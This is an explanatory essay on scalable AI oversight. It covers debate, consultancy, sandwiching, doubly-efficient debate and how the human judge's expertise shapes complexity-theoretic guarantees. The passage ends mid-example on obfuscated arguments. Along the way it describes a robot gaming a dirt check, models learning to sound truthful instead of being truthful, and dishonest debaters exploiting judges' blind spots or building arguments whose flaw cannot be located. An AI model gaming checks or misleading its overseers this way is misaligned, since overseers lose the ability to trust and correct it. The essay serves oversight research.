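# Which human sets the bound: how differences in expertise among overseers and judges affect AI oversight

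## Why does AI oversight theory treat the human judge as an algorithm?

AI oversight means evaluating, correcting and approving what AI systems produce. Developers rely on it during training, when people's ratings of a model's answers shape what the model learns. Users rely on it afterwards, when someone must decide whether to accept a diagnosis, contract or software that a model has written. The person who does this work is an overseer. Researchers usually call the overseer a judge when the task is to pick the right side or the right answer.

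Much AI output is easy to judge, such as whether a chatbot's poem rhymes. Judging is harder when people can't tell whether the output is good by looking at it, and one cause is a shortage of time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. A person could tell how well the robot had done by inspecting the office for a few hours, but training requires far more judgements than people have time to make this way. Developers therefore use quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which a robot can pass by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

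Missing knowledge is another cause. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) discusses "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and the AI writes it. A user who has never programmed can click through the program but cannot find a security hole in its code.

Recent mathematics shows that experts also struggle to understand AI's work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it; one of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, called it "not written for humans". A month later the company released 722 more papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians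 in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favourite problems among them and could not understand the solution. OpenAI has since retracted or amended several of the papers.

Software can do part of the checking. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer verify a proof line by line, but a person still has to confirm that the Lean code matches the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not match the paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution.

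An overseer who knows they are lost can at least withhold approval, which is better than approving something false because it reads well. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation*, that bad mathematics used to come with bad writing, and that AI "has broken that signal". The same weakness also does harm during training. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, training on their ratings teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

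### Scalable oversight and the methods under test

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not evaluate unaided. For example, a shopkeeper who cannot follow a tax return prepared by an AI might have a second AI mark the doubtful entries, then check only those against the receipts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask for a method that stays effective even after models reach broadly human-level performance.

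Debate is one such method, in which two debaters argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it for training AI systems in *AI safety via debate*, and they illustrate it with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can weigh the point once a debater raises it. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to determine whether this holds in a given setting.

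Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. For example, a driver might ask a mechanic whether the gearbox needs replacing, after a coin toss has decided which answer the mechanic must defend. The driver can ask as many questions as he likes, but no second mechanic contradicts the first. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, the likely reason is the presence of an opponent.

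Sandwiching is an experimental design that Bowman and colleagues take from a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Non-experts use a model to attempt a task, and domain experts supply the standard for judging their results. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. In Cotra's example, people without clinical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, but cannot consult clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians take part only at the end, when they grade the result.

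### P, NP and PSPACE in plain words

Researchers running an experiment can recruit people and observe what they do, but a mathematical guarantee needs an exact description of what the judge can work out. Irving and colleagues took their description of the judge from computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input.

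An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For example, long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² small multiplications, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Trying every setting of n on/off switches takes more than polynomial time, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings, and a hundred switches have about 10³⁰ of them. Computer scientists roughly define a feasible computation as one that runs in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves.

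NP is the class of problems where a "yes" may be hard to find but is easy to check once somebody supplies the evidence. Suppose a couple has to seat every wedding guest at one of two tables, subject to a list of demands. Each demand consists of three wishes, at least one of which must be met, such as "Ann sits at table one, or Bob sits at table two, or Carol sits at table two". With many guests and demands, finding a plan that meets every demand may take an enormous search, but checking a finished plan takes one pass down the list. This is an instance of the satisfiability problem, which Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) use in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* to explain how an AI could prove an answer to someone unable to find it. It is unknown whether every problem with easily checked answers also has easily found ones. This is the "P versus NP" question, and most computer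 scientists expect the answer to be no.

PSPACE limits memory but not time, like giving someone a modest-sized notebook and letting them erase and rewrite its pages for longer than the age of the universe. The class contains all of NP and is thought to contain much more, such as perfect play in a version of the board game Go with a limit on the number of turns.

### How a debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replace the human with the polynomial-time judge, an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. The AI systems may have unlimited computing power, so H is the only limit. They ask which questions an AI can learn to answer correctly from H's verdicts alone. In the table, q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

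| What H does | When the answer is "yes" | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question itself | H(q) | P |
| Checks an answer that one AI offers with evidence x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Decides after Alice argues x and Bob replies y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | the next level above NP |
| Decides after a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) | PSPACE |

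The second row is direct judging, which stops at NP because H must be able to check the evidence alone. The third row adds Bob, so Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives every reply he could make. H never has to think of those replies, since Bob has every reason to find the best one. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition for Alice to win. The last row gives the theorem that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a suitably chosen polynomial-time judge.

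The possible arguments on a question, the replies to them, and the replies to those form a tree. With ten possible replies at each of twenty turns, the tree holds 10²⁰ different debates, and the full reason for the right answer may be spread over all of them. The judge sees only one path, but that can be enough because two strong opponents chose it. If Alice had left a weak point anywhere, Bob would have steered the debate towards it, so the debate ends at the weakest point in her case. If her claim holds there, it holds elsewhere, so the judge has to assess only the end of the path. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching two Go professionals, who could not have chosen the moves but can count the score.

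They also work through an example of counting the primes up to some limit. For instance, there are six primes from 1 to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. The rules make her say how many lie in each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. She gives four for 1 to 8, which is correct, and three for 9 to 16, which is one too many. Bob points to the second half. Alice splits it again, claiming one prime in 9 to 12 and two in 13 to 16, and Bob points to 13 to 16. She then claims one in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16. Bob points to the last pair, and Alice must name the prime, so she says 15. The judge divides 15 by three, which shows it isn't prime, and Alice loses. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no error to point to.

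A debate is unnecessary for 16 numbers, but there are about 10³⁰ numbers of up to a hundred binary digits, and a debate still needs to halve the candidates only a hundred times. The judge does some addition along the way and tests a single number at the end.

### Where the algorithm and the person part ways

Irving and colleagues did not claim to have proved anything about people. They wrote that debate is for "fuzzy humans as judges", that the algorithm helps with intuition, and that the complexity arguments "are analogies only". The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that one can choose the judge, H, to suit the problem. If the problem is counting primes, for example, one picks an H that can test for primes. Nobody can pick a human who is sure to have exactly the skill a problem needs and to use it without lapses.

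Some analyses treat the human judge more literally as an algorithm. Bowman and colleagues list market making, Hubinger's variant of debate, in which a single debater tries at each turn to change the judge's belief as much as possible. Its complexity analysis assumes that the human reliably solves every problem in P and none beyond it, and that the AI is perfect at its task. Under these assumptions, the method reaches EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, which contains PSPACE.

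No actual person fits that description, and the mismatch runs in both directions. Most people could solve a satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten short clauses, such as a wedding with nine demands, although satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in NP. The same people cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that task is in P. At one multiplication per second it would take more than 31,000 years. A complexity class describes how the work grows as inputs get longer without end, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time, memory and patience. (Strictly, satisfiability with fewer than ten clauses is in P as well, which only confirms how little the label tells us about what somebody can do in an afternoon.)

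Treating the judge as an algorithm also ignores what the judge knows. A problem belongs to P if a fast algorithm for it exists, whether or not anybody has found it. A program that contains a proof of Fermat's last theorem can print it almost instantly, but a mathematician who has never seen the proof cannot do the same. "Polynomial-time" therefore covers both a judge who knows the decisive fact and one who does not, though in practice that difference may be all there is to expertise.

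Lechner and colleagues make a similar point about the machine. If no physically possible computer can efficiently do more than a standard computer (possibly a quantum one), then no AI, however capable, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone those of PSPACE. They think an AI's advantage over people will more likely come from having learned facts about the world that people have not. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It seems to solve a very hard computational problem, probably because it has learned which cases nature tends to produce. This seems to me the most damaging objection to using a purely computational stand-in for the human judge.

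 Gaps in knowledge differ from one person to the next, and a bound on running time does not measure them.

The theory also assumes that H never errs. Lechner and colleagues studied a judge who sometimes does, in a model where the debaters learn from the judge's verdicts over many rounds. They constructed problems on which a learner with a faultless judge makes at most d mistakes in total, but k wrong verdicts raise that total to at least the order of d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, k wrong labels add little more than k mistakes in the long run. The constructed problems are worst cases, so they do not predict how often a real debate would go wrong, but they rule out a general guarantee that a few wrong verdicts do little harm.

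Some later theory includes the human explicitly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) still uses an algorithm as the judge, but lets it ask a few questions of a human oracle, a theoretical device that answers as a person would. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the human the verifier and states its guarantees in terms of two rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human performs the check incorrectly. Anyone applying the result has to supply both rates, and the second depends on who is doing the checking.

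The idealised judge is still useful, because a method that failed even with perfect debaters and a tireless judge would hardly be worth trying on people. The proof also shows how debate is supposed to work, by narrowing a large disagreement down to a small one. How small it must become depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", terms from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge who knows basic mathematics but no category theory could still see that the inference is valid, though they expect the example to leave readers uneasy. A category theorist could have ended the debate at the lemma, while a truck driver who last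 did mathematics at school might need it to go on much longer, or might never reach a step he could check. The theorem uses H for all three judges and doesn't specify whose abilities H stands for.

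## Is there one human complexity class, or one for each person?

A truck driver and a mathematician can differ as judges in at least four ways. One may work faster, know things the other does not, make fewer slips, or hold more of an argument in mind at once. Complexity theory has a counterpart for each difference but treats them very unequally. A difference in speed disappears from the theory, while a difference in knowledge can change which questions a judge is able to answer at all. (The division into four does not come from the literature. It applies textbook definitions to people, for whom nobody designed them.)

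### Speed, knowledge, slips and memory

Suppose the mathematician checks a line of algebra in one minute and the driver in ten. A proof of n lines takes her n minutes and him 10n. Both times grow in proportion to n, so both judges work in polynomial time, and this would hold even if the driver were a million times slower. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that complexity theorists are interested in gaps so vast that they amount to differences in kind, such as the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The difference between 10 seconds and 20 looks more like a matter for engineers.

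Aaronson also raises an objection to treating polynomial time as efficient. By that standard, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is efficient and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is not, yet on an input a million symbols long, the first needs 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps and the second about one. He replies that such cases are rare, and that polynomial time has usually turned out to mean fast in practice. That record comes from computers, though. Human overseers have limited hours, and in an eight-hour day the mathematician gets through 480 lines while the driver gets through 48.

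Some apparent differences in speed are differences in knowledge. Someone adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time needs 999 additions, while someone who knows the formula only has to multiply 1,000 by 1,001 and halve the result. If the last number has n digits, adding one at a time takes up to about 10ⁿ steps and the formula takes about n², so the difference is more than a constant factor.

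Complexity theory has two ways to represent knowledge that an algorithm could not compute itself. One is an advice string, an extra text of polynomial length that the algorithm may consult. The text must be the same for every question of a given length, so it resembles a reference book that a student packs before seeing the exam. Nobody needs a method for computing the advice, so with the right string a polynomial-time algorithm can solve some problems that no algorithm can solve unaided.

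The other way is an oracle, which answers any query, however hard, in one step. It suits know-how that nobody could write down, such as a driver's sense that a load is about to shift. Giving the same algorithm a different oracle can change the class of problems it solves.

A mathematician and a driver can each know things the other doesn't. Suppose an AI writes a delivery schedule that keeps someone at the wheel for six hours without stopping. European rules require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, so the driver rejects the schedule at a glance. The mathematician, who doesn't know the rule, checks that the distances add up and approves it. She is still the better judge of proofs, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

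Slips are random errors, such as misreading a 3 as an 8. Complexity theory allows an algorithm to err at random as long as it is right with a probability clearly above one half, because repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes errors rare. If an algorithm is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent runs is right about 98% of the time. A careless judge and a careful one therefore end up in the same class. Repetition doesn't remove a systematic error, because the judge would make it on every attempt. Such an error usually comes from missing or mistaken knowledge, so it counts as a difference in knowledge rather than a slip.

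The remaining difference is how much a judge can hold in mind. Complexity theory measures memory separately from time, but it ignores a fixed difference, such as four items against seven, just as it ignores a fixed difference in speed. Writing things down also narrows the gap, but it helps less when a judge has to see how several things fit together. For example, a judge has to keep three passages in mind at once to tell whether clause 47 of a contract contradicts clause 3, given a definition in an annex. In the oracle models below, every query has a length, and a person's memory roughly limits how long a query can usefully be. A judge with less memory therefore needs the argument split into more, smaller steps.

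Strictly speaking, there is no human complexity class, because a person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and a computer could look up all the answers in a finite table. To define a class, one has to idealise the person as an oracle with an answer to every possible question. Each person then defines a class. People who differ only in speed or random slips share the same class, but people who know different things may not.

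### Best, average and actual people

The idea of putting a person inside a model of computation predates debate. In 2007, Shahaf and Amir proposed the human-assisted Turing machine, an extension of the Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that can pass some of its questions to a human. Yampolskiy summarises several versions in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. The simplest represents the human as a list of the kinds of question they can decide, each in constant time. Others give each kind of question an answering time that grows with the question's length, a probability that the human answers correctly, or a utility that reflects how people perform better when paid.

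These versions cover most of the differences between the driver and the mathematician. The list represents knowledge, the time represents speed, and the probability represents slips. Nothing in Yampolskiy's summary represents working memory. The summary does include payment, which the fourfold division lacks and which could make a difference because the same person may judge better for a fee. Writing one list for the driver and another for the mathematician would produce two different machines.

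The model's probability that a judge is right doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A judge who is right on 90% of questions about contracts may know the law but make a mistake on one reading in ten, or she may always be right about nine-tenths of contract law and always wrong about the rest. Rereading would reduce her errors only in the first case.

Yampolskiy defines two human oracles, neither of which corresponds to an individual person. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds. HumanBest is the union of all human minds, not the single most capable person, so it can do anything that any human being can do. For example, HumanBest could answer questions about both category theory and the rules on drivers' hours, while HumanAverage's answers about category theory would mostly be guesses, because most people have never studied it.

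The choice between HumanBest and HumanAverage determines what counts as humanly possible. Yampolskiy calls a question an AI problem if a human oracle can solve it, but this definition does not specify whether the oracle is HumanBest or HumanAverage. HumanBest can check a proof that only a dozen living mathematicians understand well enough to check, but HumanAverage probably cannot. An organisation that wanted to imitate HumanBest would have to find those mathematicians and know that it should believe them, which is much of the difficulty of oversight.

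Yampolskiy also describes a definition from computer security that explicitly accounts for differences between people. Ahn and colleagues (2003) required that a nonzero fraction of people answer the problem correctly with more than a set probability. That fraction could be nearly everybody, as for reading a distorted word on a website, or one person in a million. It shows how rare capable judges are, but doesn't help identify them.

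### What doubly-efficient debate guarantees

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) added a human oracle to the theory of debate, because classical methods for checking a powerful prover's work need an exact description of the task, and nobody has one for human judgement. An oracle is a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Some of the best-known theorems about checking a single prover become false when the computation depends on a black box. The paper recovered efficient checking by making two provers compete.

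Their model starts with a program M, which may be a set of instructions in ordinary language, some requiring human judgement. In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials of at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so at that step M queries the oracle O, which returns yes or no.

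In the debate, Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her predictions of what the human would answer. Bob either accepts the result or points to one step that he says is wrong. The verifier checks only that step. If the step depends on judgement, the verifier asks an actual person. Alice loses if the step is wrong and wins otherwise.

The theorem covers any question that M can decide in T steps with oracle queries of length l. It gives a debate in which the honest debater works for O(T log T) time, while the verifier works for O(l log T) time and makes O(1) queries to the human oracle. O(…) means "at most a fixed multiple of", so O(1) sets a fixed limit on the number of queries. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, says that in this basic protocol the human answers at most one query, whether Alice has written a thousand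 steps or a billion. The debate is "doubly" efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the verifier, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. In the original theory of debate, the honest debater might have needed unlimited power too.

The guarantee is relative to the person behind O. Suppose three caffeine trials of equal size pass every other test and find that caffeine raised exam marks by 2, 1 and 9 points. In the trial with the 9-point gain, a third of the caffeine group dropped out before the exam, and the researchers compared only the students who stayed. A statistician calls this a clear flaw, because the students who struggled may have been the ones who left. The driver sees nothing wrong with it. The statistician leaves that trial out and gets an average of 1.5 points, while the driver includes it and gets 4. If the question is whether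 caffeine adds at least 3 points, the answer is no with the statistician as judge and yes with the driver.

The theorem holds for both judges. With the driver as O, the program's output is "yes", so the debater who argues for "yes" is by definition the honest one, and the protocol ensures that this debater can win. Changing the person changes the function that the debate computes. Under the theorem, a judge can reach with one judgement the verdict that the same judge would have reached by examining every step. This saves a great deal of work, but the verdict can still be wrong.

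In an actual debate, Bob could explain to the driver why the missing students matter, and the driver might well be persuaded. An oracle can't learn this way, because it returns a fixed answer to each query, and an explanation counts only if the query includes it. The model may therefore underestimate how well debate works between AI systems that explain things well. It may also overestimate how well debate works, because a judge who can learn from explanations can also be misled by bad ones.

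The companion post assumes a well-informed judge in some places. It has the AI predict what "a human expert" would have answered about the caffeine studies. It also retells the story of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted New York State laws that gave him great power. The legislators who passed them did not know how much power they were giving him. Pointing out the decisive phrase would not have been enough for a legislator who didn't know its legal meaning, and the post suggests that checking such a text directly would take very knowledgeable lawyers.

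The conference version of the paper, published under the same title (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), uses a different judge. Because people disagree about fuzzy questions, it models human judgement as a random process that picks a person at random and asks for their opinion. Alice now has to state the share of people who would say yes. If she predicts that three-quarters of raters will find a flaw in a study and Bob objects, the verifier asks a sample of raters. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to her prediction.

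This version takes O(K²) queries, where K measures how much the final answer can shift when those shares shift slightly. A few wrong entries barely move an average over a population, but a single one reverses the answer to whether the number of yes votes is odd or even. If K stays fixed, so does the number of queries, however long the task. With K equal to 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million samples of human judgement. This figure shows only that a fixed number of queries can be large, because proofs of this kind seldom aim for small constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the main theorem in Lean with different ones.

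When the human is picked at random, a difference in knowledge looks like noise. Suppose one rater in twenty understands why drop-outs matter. A debater then wins by correctly predicting that 5% of raters will find a flaw. If the raters are all statisticians, the correct prediction might be 95%. Whoever recruits the raters therefore determines the correct prediction before the debate begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible and leave open whether their results extend to an oracle that gives wrong answers on some subset of queries.

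The choice of person also affects how many steps the debaters must write. The theorem assumes that they can break the task into steps that the human can judge. Suppose a mathematician can follow an argument in 1,000 large steps, but the driver needs each of them split into 1,000 small ones. A complete argument for the driver then has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a shortcut in which Alice writes the 1,000 large steps, Bob picks one, and Alice expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps.

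The shortcut can fail when the debaters themselves don't know whether a large step is right. For example, suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains none. Bob can use a fast test to tell that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors could take him longer than the age of the universe. He knows that some interval must contain a factor, but not which one to challenge. This is an obfuscated argument, a false case whose error neither side can locate. A judge who can assess the large steps directly doesn't need the shortcut, so with a less knowledgeable judge the debate may fail as well as take longer.

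### How few bits a judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count bits, a much more basic unit than oracle queries, which may ask for difficult judgements. Their debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits that a verifier must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly. Text the verifier doesn't read doesn't count, so the debaters may write as much as they like.

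Suppose the task is a computation by a circuit of 1,024 gates, each of which combines two bits into one, typically by outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes 10 bits because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, and Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, for a total of 13 bits. For a circuit of any size s, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits.

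If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so it leads to at most two choices of where to look next. After ℓ readings, all the possible routes together cover fewer than 2ˡ places, and each of the question's n bits must lie on some route. A judge who chooses at random what to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, still needs at least log₂(n) − 3 readings.

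The 2026 paper's main theorem is that the problems decidable with O(log n) readings are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE, the class debate already reaches, with an advice string added. The constants hidden by the O matter here too. In the paper's example, an input of a million bits needs only around 20 readings, but by its formula a checking circuit with a million gates would need 23. A circuit with a trillion gates would need 43, which is still fewer bits than a six-letter word takes up in ordinary computer text.

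The advice string supplies part of the judge's competence. In one half of the proof, the advice is a table that the verifier uses to find which bit to read next, given the bits read so far, and which verdict to return at the end. A judge who can follow the table and tell a 0 from a 1 needs no other ability. The result is encouraging for the driver, but only because someone else has supplied the right table and cut the argument into pieces that need no understanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of adding queries about human values as an open problem. The logarithmic bound therefore applies to the number of clerical readings, and nobody has shown that it also applies to the number of judgements a person must make about a medical diagnosis or a law.

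### An example with 1,024 steps

Fewer readings also give the judge fewer chances to make a mistake. In an illustrative example that is not from the paper, an argument has 1,024 steps, and each reading has the same independent probability of going wrong. A verdict counts as safe only if no reading goes wrong, which is a strict standard because a judge can make a mistake and still reach the right verdict. The table compares reading every step with making 10 readings (the base-2 logarithm of 1,024) or 13 (the number in the protocol for 1,024 gates).

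| Judge | All 1,024 steps | 10 readings | 13 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% error per reading | 36% safe | 99% safe | 99% safe |
| 10% error per reading | about 0% | 35% | 25% |
| 10% error, majority of five readings of each item | about 0% | 92% | 89% |

The careful judge in the first row makes one slip in a thousand readings and has only a 36% chance (0.999¹⁰²⁴) of reading the whole argument without a slip. With ten readings, the chance is 99%. The careless judge has practically no chance of reading the whole argument without a slip, and a 35% chance with ten readings.

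Reading each item five times and taking the majority cuts the careless judge's error per item from 10% to 0.86%, because at least three of the five readings must be wrong for the majority to be wrong. This raises the chance of judging all ten items correctly from 35% to about 92%, using 50 readings in total. A careless judge who re-reads a few items is therefore much more reliable than a careful judge who reads everything once. If all errors were random slips, it would hardly matter who did the judging.

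Now suppose that one of the ten readings depends on the term "gross vehicle weight", and that the judge is the mathematician, who wrongly believes it excludes the load. Even if she reads the item five times with perfect attention, she reaches the same wrong conclusion each time because she never learned the definition. Her chance of a safe verdict is zero, whereas the driver needs to read the item only once.

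An opponent makes this kind of error worse. Suppose a judge makes no random errors but always misjudges certain steps, which make up 0.1% of all steps and are scattered at random across arguments. The chance that a 1,024-step argument contains none of them is again 36%. In the other 64% of cases, Bob can point to one of these steps, and the judge will wrongly rule against Alice even though her whole argument is correct. Bob would know which step to choose because the doubly-efficient model assumes that both debaters can predict the judge's answers. The chance of a safe verdict therefore stays at 36%, whereas debate raised it to 99% when errors were equally common but random. This is one reason to suspect that debate could mislead judges below some level of ability.

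## Is there a level of ability above which any judge will do?

Debate may work equally well with any judge above a certain level of ability. An organisation could then set a pass mark and choose any judge who meets it. Irving and Askell (2019) suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate might have such a threshold, because it amplifies both the strengths and the weaknesses of the judge.

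Suppose two managers use AI debates to choose between job applicants, and both are slightly prejudiced against people over fifty. A debater tells the first manager that nothing in an older candidate's application supports her doubts about his energy. She is embarrassed and drops the objection. When a debater tells the second manager that older people can't learn new software, he is pleased and rules for that debater. Training rewards debaters for winning, so they learn to talk about the applicants' work with the first manager and about their age with the second. As a result, debate makes the first manager fairer than she was alone and the second more prejudiced.

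Under the threshold hypothesis, debate helps judges above some level of ability and misleads those below it. Irving and Askell called this "only intuition" and doubted it themselves. There could be a very wide range of ability in which debate neither reliably helps nor reliably misleads, and many people could fall within it. The threshold could also vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them. Irving and Askell did not know whether people are above or below the threshold, but they hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" who were safely above it.

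Irving and Askell's informal trials show how much the required ability can vary. In one game, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that is hidden from the judge. They argue about what each part of the picture shows, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by narrowing the dispute until one pixel exposed the lie, so the judge needed little more than the ability to tell brown from grey. Irving and Askell were wary of this result because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, and an AI might not.

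In another trial, experts in theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson whether P probably equals BPP, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may make random choices and occasionally err. The layperson misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater couldn't tell what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. For the next debate, Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout. The ability a judge needs may therefore depend on the rules of the debate as well as its subject.

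### Can anyone reach any conclusion, given enough steps?

Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, has a related idea about amplification, a method in which copies of an AI assistant split a hard question into easier ones and combine the answers. The whole team then supervises the training of a stronger assistant. Amplification works only if a large enough team of limited reasoners can do whatever a brilliant one can. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls a reasoner universal if it can carry out any computation by reflecting for long enough. The argument is that every difficult insight is a chain of smaller, easier ones. Christiano thinks that most humans above some level of intelligence are universal and that chimpanzees aren't.

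Zhu illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time needed by 100. Then someone with an IQ of 120 could prove it in two billion years.

If this is right, expertise only saves time, but it may save a lot of it. At the same rates, a check that takes one hour for the person with an IQ of 160 would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, for the person with an IQ of 120. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reaches a similar conclusion from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and an AI's reasoning are both computations, so we should be able to rewrite whatever the AI does as steps that a human can judge.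 The number of steps grows only polynomially, but if it is squared, 100,000 steps for the AI become ten billion for the human.

Zhu's example assumes its conclusion, that a less able person always makes some progress at a fixed rate of exchange. This is more plausible for arithmetic than for work that depends on intuition. A bilingual judge may notice immediately that a translated joke is no longer funny without being able to say why, and a debater can't break that reaction into steps for a judge who speaks only one of the languages. Zhu mentions translation as a difficult case and reports Christiano's view that at some point one may have to rely simply on the fact that one thing usually leads to another. If some judgements can't be broken down any further, some judges will fail at them however much help they get.

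Reflection also can't supply facts about the world. The mathematician who didn't know the European rule on drivers' breaks could think for two billion years without discovering that the required break is 45 minutes. Somebody has to tell her, and she has to know whom to believe. Zhu suggests a general remedy for missing knowledge: let team members read from and write to a shared memory, so that people who don't know calculus might accumulate what they need to build a rocket. But the memory can hold the rule on breaks only if someone who knows it writes it down.

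Even a universal judge could be misled in a debate. Zhu raises the possibility that some people are rational enough to reach only correct conclusions after long thought, provided nobody is trying to mislead them, but in a debate one side usually is. A judge who can follow every valid argument may still be persuaded by an invalid one, so she could be above the universality threshold but below the one Irving and Askell have in mind.

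In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define the idea more precisely. Roughly, a system is universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation. To say what "better informed" means, he brings in an evaluator with beliefs of their own. Write 𝔼 for the evaluator's expectations and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for those of the two systems under comparison. The first system dominates the second if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two systems' beliefs,

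𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ].

For example, suppose a debate puts the safe load of a bridge at 20 tonnes and a rival calculation puts it at 30. If the debate dominates the calculation, an evaluator who hears both figures will expect the safe load to be about 20.

The definition makes universality depend on the evaluator. Christiano writes that, from his own perspective, a debate he judges may be universal, but one Alice judges can't be unless he believes she knows everything he knows. He considers this a defect and hopes for a better definition. Until there is one, anyone who claims that "any judge will do" has to say from whose perspective.

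### When nobody can find the flaw

A careful judge can also fail because the debaters can't show her where the error is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran physics debates with human debaters and judges. The workers they first recruited online often judged badly, apparently because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The reasoning test selected for judging skill, and requiring a wrong physics answer made sure the debate questions would still be hard for them.

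They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, like the false primality argument described earlier, about ordinary physics questions. The recipe starts from the answer a debater has to defend, whether or not it is true. For example, suppose that the dishonest debater has to argue that a certain van may legally carry a certain load, when in fact it may not. He chooses a relevant fact that neither debater is sure of, such as whether the rear axle is rated above two tonnes, and makes two claims:

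1. The axle is rated above two tonnes.
2. If the axle is rated above two tonnes, the van may carry the load.

Together these claims imply the false conclusion that the van may carry the load, so at least one of them is false. If the axle is rated above two tonnes, the second claim is false. If it isn't, the first is false, and the second counts as true in formal logic because its condition isn't met. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, and therefore that exactly one claim is wrong, but doesn't know which one.

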